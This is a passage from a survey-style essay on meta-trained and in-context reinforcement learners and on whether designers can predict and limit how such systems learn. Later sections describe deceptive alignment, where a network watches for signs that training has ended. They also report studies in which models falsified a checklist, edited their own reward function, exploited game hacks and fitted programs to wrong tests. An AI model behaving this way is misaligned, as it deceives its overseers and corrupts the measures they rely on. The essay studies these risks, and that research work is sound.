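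A longer context also helps only if it contains useful information. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares contexts of one step and eight steps in simulated control tasks. The longer context clearly helped an agent that had to run at an unknown target speed. It made little difference in a navigation task with rare rewards, where it mattered more whether the recorded steps contained any information about the goal. Moeini and colleagues also cite a proof that, without strong assumptions, a network trained by imitation cannot improve on the policies in its data if its context holds only one trajectory.

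The outer objective can sometimes select a known algorithm without any demonstration of it. Moeini and colleagues describe work by Chanwoo Park and colleagues, who trained language models to minimise regret directly, without showing them the right actions. For a single layer of linear attention, Park and colleagues proved that running Follow-the-Regularized-Leader minimises a version of this objective. This hand-written algorithm favours the choices that would have worked best so far, with a penalty that keeps its choices from changing too sharply.

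The table's experiment on the outer optimiser isolates the optimiser's effect less well, because Duan and colleagues changed the teaching signal along with the training method. Turing (1950) explained that the signal matters because a teacher who communicates only through rewards and punishments can convey no more information than their number allows. Singh and colleagues' experiment is a better test of the optimiser because they added a penalty on large weights without changing the data or labels. The penalty could keep in-context learning from fading.

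The balance of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a study of how to train language-model agents to use their context, analyses a bandit with two contexts and two actions. Say that action 1 is right in context A and action 2 in context B, and that A makes up a share ρ of the training tasks. The network's preference for action 1 is the sum of a term that depends on the context and a bias b that does not. If the network starts with no preference, the slope of its average reward with respect to the bias is

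dJ/db = (2ρ − 1)/4

The slope is zero when ρ = 0.5 and 0.2 when ρ = 0.9. In the second case, the first updates already train the network to favour action 1 whatever the context. *Connect the Dots* proves that REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes rewarded actions more probable, ends with a policy that uses the context if the tasks are balanced enough. Training on unbalanced tasks leaves the network with a habit that generalises badly.

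Language-model agents also provide evidence on when to freeze the weights. *COEVO* (2026) finds that an agent's attention to different parts of its prompt shifts considerably during reinforcement learning. With a fixed, detailed prompt, the agent's choices also become less varied. Two copies frozen at different times would therefore use the same context differently, but neither measurement shows which copy would learn a new task better.

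### Is the objective a specification?

One view of these results is that designers still specify the learning rule, but indirectly. Russell and Norvig (1995) illustrate this with a pocket calculator in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. The calculator's designer can require that for every positive number x, the display shows a positive z with z² = x, accurate to 15 digits. This requirement determines every answer without listing any square roots, and the designer can leave the method open.

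For a learned rule, the objective and the tasks replace this requirement. With log loss and a given distribution of coins, exactly one prediction is best after each possible history of flips. A designer who trains on coins from Beta(10,10) has therefore chosen a cautious learner, even without knowing the formula it should follow. Ortega and colleagues include two less obvious choices in the specification. Designers decide what the network receives and outputs at each step, and they hide the task's identity from it. If the inputs included the coin's bias, the best network would use that value directly and would not learn from the flips.

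This view works well for small problems. Mikulik and colleagues could calculate the Bayesian solution for their coin tasks and short bandit tasks, and their trained networks matched it closely. When designers can calculate the optimum and training comes close to it, they have specified the rule as far as its behaviour on those tasks is concerned.

But the *Connect the Dots* bandit shows how this view can fail. Using the context is the best policy whenever both contexts occur, so the optimum is the same at ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9. The network learns different things at these two values because of the path that training takes. Raventós and colleagues' networks also depart from the optimum, but more usefully, because falling short of it let them solve new tasks.

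The calculator comparison also fails for larger systems. Anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy for the Adaptive Agent's generated worlds. By writing down an objective and a task generator, designers choose an optimum without knowing what it is, and they may be unable to say how the best learner would explore. Assuming that they know the optimum because they specified it would resemble a fallacy that Turing considered common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately grasps all its consequences.

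### Many rules can pass the same training

A weaker claim is that designers specify a selection pressure. Training removes rules that do badly on the training tasks, and many different rules may survive. Turing also described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought there were probably "a very large number of satisfactory solutions". He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

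A sequence of 100 coin flips has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible histories, so training can cover almost none of them. The network can still learn to predict well because only the number of heads matters, and that number has just 101 possible values. Ortega and colleagues point out that such regularities reduce what a network has to learn, and that without them the number of separate cases can grow exponentially with the length of the history. But the loss only measures predictions on histories that occurred in training. A network that counts heads and one that uses some other summary could make the same predictions on all of those histories but different predictions on the rest.

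Some experiments found this variety directly. In Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments, training produced two different strategies for labelling a new point. Xie and colleagues found that transformers and LSTMs differed widely in how well they used examples, even though their losses on ordinary text were almost equal.

Other experiments produced little variety. Mikulik and colleagues' networks all approached the same solution, and Wang and colleagues' value-estimating transformer consistently learned TD when the tasks were sufficiently varied. The selection view is consistent with both outcomes, so designers can't predict from it alone which one they will get.

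The two views are more compatible than they first appear. Where training covers the relevant histories well, the objective largely determines behaviour, so calculating its optimum is a good way to predict what the network will do. Elsewhere the architecture, the optimiser and chance have more influence, and designers have specified less than they may think. On either view, a designer who cares about some situation should include it in training often enough to affect the loss. The bandits with good even arms made up 5% of Laskin and colleagues' training cases, which was not enough for the network trained on reward.

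### A program that never changes

A more radical view is that training produces no new learning rule, and that the "learning" is a program running as its designers arranged. Once the weights are frozen, the network computes the same function of its context on the first pull of a slot machine as on the last. Russell and Norvig observe that any agent can be described by a table listing its action after every possible sequence of inputs. For 100 pulls on two machines that either pay or don't, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible histories, and the weights determine the network's response to each one before the first pull.

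Turing discussed the classic version of this argument, Ada Lovelace's 1842 remark that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". He also asked how a learning machine's rules could change when a full description of the machine must already cover how it reacts to any history. He accepted that the full rules never change and that learning changes only less ambitious rules, which are valid temporarily. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States.

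His answer also applies to hand-written algorithms. The code of a Q-learning program stays the same while its value estimates change, and its next action is also a fixed function of its history, apart from any random choices. If following fixed rules meant that a system could not learn, no computer program would ever have learned anything, so the objection is no reason to treat a frozen network differently.

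RL² differs from Turing's proposed "child machine" in where its permanent rules come from. Turing's machine would start with little built-in mechanism, and people would educate it. Programmers would write its permanent rules, and education would change its temporary ones. In RL², people write the outer loop, and the outer loop produces the weights, which serve as the permanent rules after training. The weights govern how a hidden state changes from one bandit pull to the next.

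Duan and colleagues knew how to order a network, in Lovelace's phrase, to earn reward over a whole trial, but could not have specified the resulting exploration strategy beforehand or written it down afterwards. Even a fixed program can be hard to predict, as Turing illustrated with a small program on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a new number.

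How new the learned rule is depends on the training method. Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues objected in 2024 that earlier in-context learners "are explicitly trained to produce this behavior", using data from reinforcement learning agents or experts. Moeini and colleagues accept that this may be true of imitation. A transformer trained to copy UCB, for example, learns a rule that people wrote. Moeini and colleagues reject the objection for networks trained on reward, because that training requires good actions or value estimates but doesn't specify how the network should produce them.

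Their reply is fair, but it understates how much the designers did to bring the learning rule about. In RL², they fed the reward back into the network, kept its memory across episodes and trained it on the total reward from the whole trial, so that learning during a trial would increase that total. They set up training to produce a learner but didn't specify how it should learn.

The fixed-program view is right that a frozen network cannot acquire a way of learning that its weights do not already allow. The learner trained only on coins with biases of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, will never give heads a probability above 0.6, no matter how many heads it sees.

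### Whose experience does a learned prior represent?

Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its behaviour is "determined by its own experience". Their example is a clock whose owner travels from California to Australia. If the manufacturer knew about the trip and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment, the clock would behave perfectly, but the intelligence would be the manufacturer's. They do not recommend complete autonomy from the start, because an agent without experience or built-in knowledge could only act at random.

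This definition divides the sources of an agent's behaviour into its own experience and the knowledge its designer built in. The prior of a meta-trained network does not fit neatly into either category. It comes from experience, but in training tasks that ended before the current task began, and it may not reflect anything the designers knew.

The textbook chapter *Designing Agents* divides computation into what designers do, what the agent does before it has to act, and what it does while acting. Learning from data beforehand belongs to the second group, which would make the prior the agent's own work. Russell and Norvig's remarks about animals suggest instead that such a prior could count as built in. A dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to its nest still mimes plugging the entrance with it. They say evolution built an assumption into the beetle's behaviour, so knowledge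 can be built in without a designer who knew it.

The second reading is more useful because it draws attention to what happens when an assumption fails. RL² resembled the beetle when it kept preferring odd-numbered arms on the reversed bandit. Its learned preference was no less rigid than one built in by a designer.

For the coin learners, one can calculate autonomy in this sense. The Bayesian prediction after s heads in n flips is a weighted average of the learner's starting estimate and the observed share of heads:

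p = (1 − k) × a/(a + b) + k × s/n, with k = n/(a + b + n)

The number k is the weight on the learner's own experience. After 8 flips, k is 80% for the network trained on Beta(1,1) and 29% for the one trained on Beta(10,10). The second network needs 80 flips to reach 80%. Both networks have the same architecture, code and objective. The designers set the degree of autonomy when they choose the training coins, and they might not notice.

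Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. But this teacher knew how the machine learned, because people had programmed it so that reward made the preceding actions more likely and punishment made them less likely. When the learning rule is itself learned, the teacher may not know how a reward will change the machine's behaviour.

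### Language models

Language models are a harder case because pretraining, their first outer loop, was not meant to produce learners. GPT-3's developers chose text to teach the model to predict text, and the mixture of tasks implicit in that text was a side effect.

In principle, their objective still defines the best response to a prompt that contains ten scored attempts at a problem, which is whatever would most probably follow such a passage in the training text. But nobody knows how often such passages occur or how they usually continue, so designers can predict almost nothing from this. If the passages are rare, a model could also treat the scores in many different ways with hardly any effect on its training loss.

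Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested how models treat rewards in the prompt. They had a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt programming problems 50 times and ScienceWorld tasks 10 times, and put its earlier attempts and their scores into each new prompt. In some runs they reversed the scores so that the worst attempts appeared best. In others they used random scores or none.

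The model improved in every condition and always did better than with independent attempts. Random scores and missing scores worked about as well as true ones. The model did slightly worse with reversed scores on the programming problems, but its results were still closer to those with true scores than to those from independent attempts. Prompts that told the model to explore, to exploit or to reason about the rewards did not change this pattern.

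Kwon and colleagues then gave six models the same five attempts with different scores attached. This removed any effect of the scores on which attempts the model went on to make. These are the results for 360 combinations of a model and a programming problem:

| Outcome | Combinations |
|---|---|
| True scores did no better than independent attempts | 213 |
| True scores helped, but random or reversed scores did at least as well | 133 |
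| True scores did better than both random and reversed scores | 14 |

The last number probably understates the effect of the scores, because a tie counts in the middle row. If a model solves an easy problem every time under all conditions, the comparison cannot show whether it used the scores.

A further measurement avoids this problem. With no scores in the prompt, showing the Qwen model its worst attempt raised the chance that it would write the same program again from 0.7% to 3.1%. Showing it its best attempt raised the chance from 1.1% to 1.8%. Adding the true scores lowered the chance to 2.5% for the worst attempt and raised it to 3.0% for the best. The scores therefore had an effect in the right direction, but the model's tendency to repeat what it had seen was stronger.

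These results conflict with those of Song and colleagues, whose models did worse when all rewards were zero. The two studies used different models and mostly different tasks, so both results may be correct for the settings tested. Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models, and the leading models of late 2026 may use scores better.

By contrast, the bandit network in the first table fell to chance when the reward was removed, because training had made it depend on the reward. A developer who adds scores to a language model's prompt changes the feedback, but this affects learning only as far as earlier training prepared the model to use feedback. For an ordinary language model, nobody designed the earlier training for this purpose. Developers regain some control by training the model further on tasks they choose, with reward counted over several attempts, as in *MAGE*. They are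 then in the same position as RL²'s designers, except that their network already has some ways of learning when they start.

### The case for handing over the rule

The best-known argument for designers to accept losing control over how a system learns comes from Sutton (2019). In *The Bitter Lesson*, he argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more and more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision.

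Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first, then stops helping, and finally holds back progress. He concludes that researchers should build in "only the meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity for themselves.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, expects machine learning methods to follow the same path as visual features, which researchers first designed by hand and later let networks learn. He proposes an AI-generating algorithm that would learn the network's architecture, its learning algorithm and its training environments. In the alternative, which he calls the manual approach, people identify all the parts a general intelligence needs and put them together by hand. He finds this daunting and thinks his own approach is more likely to succeed first, but accepts that either could. He also argues that only his approach is certain to be possible, because Darwinian evolution,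 a simple algorithm, has already produced the human mind.

DiscoRL's results on games support this case, but the record of learned optimisers is mixed. VeLO did not reliably beat its hand-written competitors, and developers of large language models have adopted Muon, a hand-designed optimiser. Zisman and colleagues made algorithm distillation much less dependent on data by building in one attention pattern by hand. Sutton could reasonably reply that such gains are the short-term benefits he describes, but then no present result can count strongly against his view.

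Sutton's examples also have agreed measures of success, such as winning at chess or transcribing a sentence correctly, and researchers tested the systems on the same kind of problem they had built them for. Under those conditions, a bad method gets a bad score. A learned rule can score well in training and still fail when conditions change, as RL² did on the reversed bandit. Sutton's evidence shows that learned methods perform better in the long run, but it doesn't show whether people understand the systems they have built.

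Clune accepts part of this. He thinks an AI-generating algorithm would probably produce a machine whose inner workings people do not understand, and he considers this one reason to keep pursuing the manual approach as well. He also thinks researchers may have to supply some elements themselves, such as the types of neuron in a network.

Under his plan, training would still determine most of the settings in the first table, including the architecture, optimiser and task distribution. He says a system could even learn to set the length of an episode. Designers would specify only the outermost objective and the starting conditions. The Adaptive Agent's curriculum, which chooses tasks according to the agent's progress, is a small step in this direction.

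Evolution shows that such a process can produce intelligence, though Clune notes that it took unfathomable amounts of computation. It provides no comparable evidence that the process can produce an intelligence with properties chosen in advance. Clune expects different runs to produce very different kinds of mind, and counts this among the scientific benefits. For a designer who needs one particular kind of behaviour, this variety would be a drawback.

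## Can designers predict, inspect and limit how such a system will learn?

A system that learns in context can behave differently after release than it did in testing, even if its weights are frozen, because it responds to its whole history and a test covers only a few of the histories it may encounter. Many tests also start with an empty context, before the system has learned anything.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) shows that such a test can miss unsafe behaviour. Its agents were language models that stored records of earlier tasks and consulted them in later ones. Unsafe behaviour appeared in the test scenarios only when the models had this memory. In a service scenario, it could start abruptly after one particular incident, so even a long test might have missed it by stopping just before that incident.

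Clearing the context is the simplest way to limit what a system learns, but it also removes everything useful the system has learned from that context. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 fell steeply when the harness kept less of its earlier work. Designers who want to keep the benefits therefore need to know what objective the inner loop optimizes.

### A reward in the context or a goal in the weights

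An RL² network receives the reward as an input, so it could learn to do whatever earns reward in the current task. But training could instead give it a fixed goal, encoded in its weights, that always accompanied reward in the training tasks. The network would then use its experience only to get better at reaching that goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so the agent may learn to reach doors or red things. The two goals lead to the same behaviour until the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

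A learner that follows the reward can also favour red at first. Suppose a red door was the right one in 99% of the training mazes and a blue door in the rest. The right door gives a reward 90% of the time, and the wrong door never does. Each unrewarded visit to a red door multiplies the odds in favour of blue by 10. After two such visits the odds are about even, and after three they favour blue by about 10 to 1, so a good learner soon switches. An agent with red things as its fixed goal will keep visiting them, perhaps by a shorter route in each episode. It gets better with experience at pursuing the wrong goal, and a test with a single visit cannot distinguish it from the good learner.

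Hubinger and colleagues study trained networks that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective they explicitly represent. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, its objective the mesa-objective, and the outer loop's criterion the base objective.

Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training can keep any mesa-objective that leads to good results on the training tasks, and once training ends, the network's actions depend on the mesa-objective alone. If the two objectives differ in new circumstances, the network may plan as well as before, but toward the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the two objectives agree the inner alignment problem. Outer alignment is the separate problem of writing a base objective that captures what the programmers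 want.

They also describe a more extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which the network pursues the base objective during training only to avoid being modified. Such a network would look for signs that training had ended. The signs they say it might detect include longer running times and larger stores of memories, and a system that learns in context accumulates both.

Hubinger and colleagues considered RL² and a similar network by Wang and colleagues the closest existing work to mesa-optimization. But their definition of mesa-optimization requires search, and a network could learn without it, for example by keeping a count for each slot machine and applying something like UCB. The best evidence of search in these small agents comes from Wang and Kurth-Nelson's 32-state task, where the network received the arrangement of rewards as input and so did not need a goal fixed in its weights.

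A trained network may also have no single objective, only many habits that worked in training. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this, and they call their work speculative. None of the experiments on meta-trained agents described so far found an explicit inner objective in conflict with the outer one. Wang and colleagues' bandit network did learn from the reward in its context, since it failed without that reward. RL²'s preference for odd-numbered arms persisted through many poor rewards, but a badly calibrated habit explains this as well as a goal does. Either would be a problem for someone relying on the agent to adapt.

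### When the feedback is wrong

An agent that follows the reward in its context avoids the red-door problem, but it depends on that reward being correct. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means getting a high score without doing the intended task. It can arise in training, when the outer loop reinforces a loophole. In-context reward hacking requires only feedback that the model can use in its next attempt, with no change to the weights. Two 2024 studies, one led by Alexander Pan and the other by Jane Pan, linked it to repeated feedback.

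In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave four OpenAI models several attempts at a task within one context. After each low-scoring attempt, the model received its reward and an instruction to reflect on how to do better. In one task, a user asks whether a checklist for an expensive experiment is complete. Some items assigned to the model are unfinished, and it can earn a high reward only by making the list look complete.

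GPT-4o mini never produced the false report in 10,000 separate first attempts, but it did in 2% of runs that allowed reflection and further attempts. Repetition alone does not explain the 2%, because the first-attempt result suggests a rate below about 0.03%, and ten unrelated attempts at that rate would produce the false report in at most about 0.3% of runs. The highest rate among the four models in runs with reflection was 97%, and more capable models tended to produce the false report more often and in fewer attempts.

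Because honest work could not earn a high reward, the experiment shows that models can find such behaviour, but not how often they would in ordinary use. It also did not include a comparison with random rewards. In the earlier experiments with programming problems, small and mid-sized models improved about as much with random scores as with true ones, so the instruction to reflect may have mattered more than the reward.

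In the most serious task, the model could edit the function that computed its reward. No model did so without further training. McKee-Reid and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on high-scoring attempts from a series of easier tasks. When the model had found those attempts through reflection, it later edited its reward function in two of three training runs, rarely but even on a first attempt. It never did so after fine-tuning on high-scoring single attempts. The outer loop had stored in the weights a tendency that began as learning in context, though the experiment was small and its results varied between runs.

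Some newer models also learn in context to exploit loopholes. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played series of text games that they could win with a hack, and their earlier games stayed in the context. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to discover the hack, then almost always repeated it. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not hack in this set-up. Each model had only 20 runs, but the delay before the first hack shows that short tests can miss this behavior.

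Learning in context is not the only cause. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Without training on these tasks, the models earned high rewards but did worse on the hidden measure. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. A study of learning in context therefore has to compare later attempts with first ones, as McKee-Reid and colleagues did.

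Wrong feedback can also spoil work that was already correct. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write programs and revise them after seeing a failed test. For 184 problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so a correct program would fail both. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had fewer correct programs after revision than before. GPT-5 often reversed a bad change once it saw a correct test. Claude's accuracy kept falling, although it rose with each revision on the unaltered problems.

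Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the most common error in most models was reinterpreting the problem so that the incorrect test made sense. That looks more like over-reliance on the feedback than a search for loopholes. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a model can rely too heavily on a score without having any tendency to cheat.

*Specification Self-Correction* (2025) describes a method for repairing flawed instructions while the model is working. The model answers, criticises its answer, then rewrites the instructions and tries again. Models initially exploited the flaws in 50 to 70% of cases, and the rewriting typically reduced the flaws by over 90%. The method works for badly written instructions, but is less suitable when the flaw lies in a sensor or a scoring program that the model cannot inspect and should not change.

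### What inspection can reach

Researchers understand learned rules best in networks small enough to compare with a known algorithm, such as a Bayesian agent or TD. In Llama, Demircan and colleagues found only signals resembling TD errors, which are one part of such a rule. None of the studies described so far recovered the complete learning rule of a large model or identified its objective.

Even a good account of a mechanism may hold only for histories like those used to test it. Gao and Gao's formula for attention worked with a few examples in the prompt but failed with eighteen. Hubinger and colleagues point out that automatic verification is limited because existing tools mainly check how a network's inputs relate to its outputs, while optimisation in their sense depends on the network's internal structure. There was also no formal definition of optimisation that a tool could check.

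An agent that stores its experience as text seems easier to inspect because anyone can read its memory, but predicting its next action also requires knowing how the model uses those records. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how agents save interactions that received good feedback and later retrieve the ones most similar to the current task. A behaviour that worked under particular conditions can then become a general strategy. Each record may be accurate and look harmless, and the fault appears only when the agent applies the behaviour to a case it doesn't suit.

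### Building in part of the rule

If a learned rule is hard to read, designers can write some of it themselves. Zisman and colleagues did this with their fixed attention pattern for repeated sequences of events, which reduced the data needed and made training more dependable. In one Dark Room experiment, their method needed just over 20 random combinations of training settings to find the best-performing network, while ordinary algorithm distillation needed more than 400.

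A control experiment shows how little such a component constrains the rest of the network. In a three-dimensional version of Dark Room, Zisman and colleagues shuffled the component's pattern so that it pointed to the wrong places. The network scored 0.51, compared with 0.52 for a network without the component and about 0.7 for one with the pattern intact. The useless component did no measurable harm, probably because the network learned to ignore it during training. For the same reason, people cannot assume that a network will rely on a component just because they understand it.

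Other designs fix more of the inner loop. In a test-time-training layer, the memory is a small model, and designers specify the loss and update rule by which it learns from the context. The layers of MesaNet, a 2025 design, solve a least-squares problem over the context so far. Designers know which calculation each of these layers performs, whereas von Oswald and colleagues had to establish this by experiment for their linear-attention layers. But training still determines what information enters the calculation and what later layers do with the result, so a layer can fit its data perfectly while the whole agent learns towards the wrong goal.

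### Changing the training records

Designers can also use the outer loop to change how a network learns to use feedback. Chen and colleagues trained models with eight billion weights on records of earlier programs and failed tests. Each model wrote the next program and received a reward equal to the share of hidden tests that program passed. The training improved the models' ordinary programming but made them more vulnerable to wrong feedback.

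They then added records in which the visible feedback was wrong but the hidden tests were still right. Simply believing the feedback no longer earned the most reward, so the model had to check it against the problem. These are the numbers of errors that GPT-5, acting as a judge, found in Qwen3 8B's revisions:

| Training | Hard-coded answers | Logic fitted to the wrong test | Changed interpretation | Total, with other errors |
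|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 73 | 67 | 89 | 229 |
| Reinforcement learning | 435 | 171 | 249 | 855 |
| The same, with wrong feedback added | 15 | 6 | 64 | 85 |

GPT-5's labels matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples. The second model, R1-Distill 8B, improved less, from 196 errors to 119. However, the more robust Qwen model did slightly worse on a separate set of programming problems with reliable feedback. Chen and colleagues attribute this to greater caution about feedback. The same would follow from the Bayesian account, because a learner trained on records with more false reports should give every report less weight.

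Designers can also put limits into the records themselves. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) give each task a cost as well as a reward. For example, an obstacle or running above a hidden speed limit might carry a cost. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost in each episode within a budget.

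An earlier method, Safe AD, imitated the learning histories of a reinforcement learning algorithm that penalises cost. It adapted badly in previous tests: it rarely reached the goal in one navigation task and earned negative returns in two running tasks. Kwon and colleagues replaced those histories with records from a teacher they wrote for each environment. The teacher explores more freely when more of its cost budget remains. Once it has found the goal or exceeded the speed limit, it switches to the best behaviour it knows that fits the remaining budget. The teacher receives only the information the student will have, so the student does not learn to repeat choices that depended on information missing from its context.

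They also varied the starting budget between records. In Dark Room, records with a fixed budget covered 179 of 400 combinations of remaining budget and reward still to come, while records with varied budgets covered all 400. Agents trained on the varied records earned more reward there at lower cost. Reward and cost both improved consistently in only one of the other four environments.

Their second addition, A-Lag, works while the agent is learning a new task. The trained network gives each action a a probability π(a), and an additional output predicts the action's immediate cost ĉ(a). A-Lag changes the probabilities to

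π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) exp(−λĉ(a))

and adjusts λ after each episode according to

λ ← λ + η (cost − budget) / B_max

where η is a step size and B_max is the largest budget in the training range. The multiplier λ starts at zero and stays between zero and a fixed maximum. In Dark Room, η = 1, B_max = 15 and the maximum is 1. If an episode costs 9 with a budget of 6, λ rises from 0 to 0.2. For two equally likely actions with predicted costs of 1 and 0, the probability of the costly one then falls from 50% to 45%. At the maximum it would be 27%. People wrote this part of the inner loop, so they can read λ at any time and know which way it will move.

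On new tasks, A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD trained on the same records in all five environments. The average hides how often each agent exceeded its budget:

| Environment | Change in share of episodes over budget | Change in final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | −4.9 points | 5 to 7% lower |
| PointGoal | −0.2 points | 5 to 7% lower |
| CarGoal | −4.3 points | 5 to 7% lower |
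| HalfCheetah | +3.5 points | 6% higher |
| Ant | −17.2 points | 18% lower |

In Ant, where a simulated four-legged robot must run within a speed limit, A-Lag roughly halved the share of episodes over budget, from 35.6% to 18.4%. But its violations exceeded the budget by about 12 on average, against 6 for Safe AD, so the average excess over all episodes was about the same. The lower cost in Ant also appeared with λ held at zero, so the multiplier did not cause it.

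Kwon and colleagues prove that raising λ never raises the expected predicted cost if the history stays the same. This does not guarantee that the agent will keep to its budget, because its actions change its history and the added output predicts only the cost of the next step. That output also learned only from the teacher's actions, so its predictions may be poor for actions the teacher never tried. In the records with varied budgets, the teacher itself exceeded its budget in 5 to 33% of episodes, depending on the environment and the teacher's skill.

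The method also relies on mistakes. The multiplier offers no protection in the first episode, and in the running tasks the teacher can find the hidden speed limit only by breaking it. This is acceptable when a violation uses up part of a budget. If the first violation would be a disaster, designers need a barrier that does not depend on what the agent learns.
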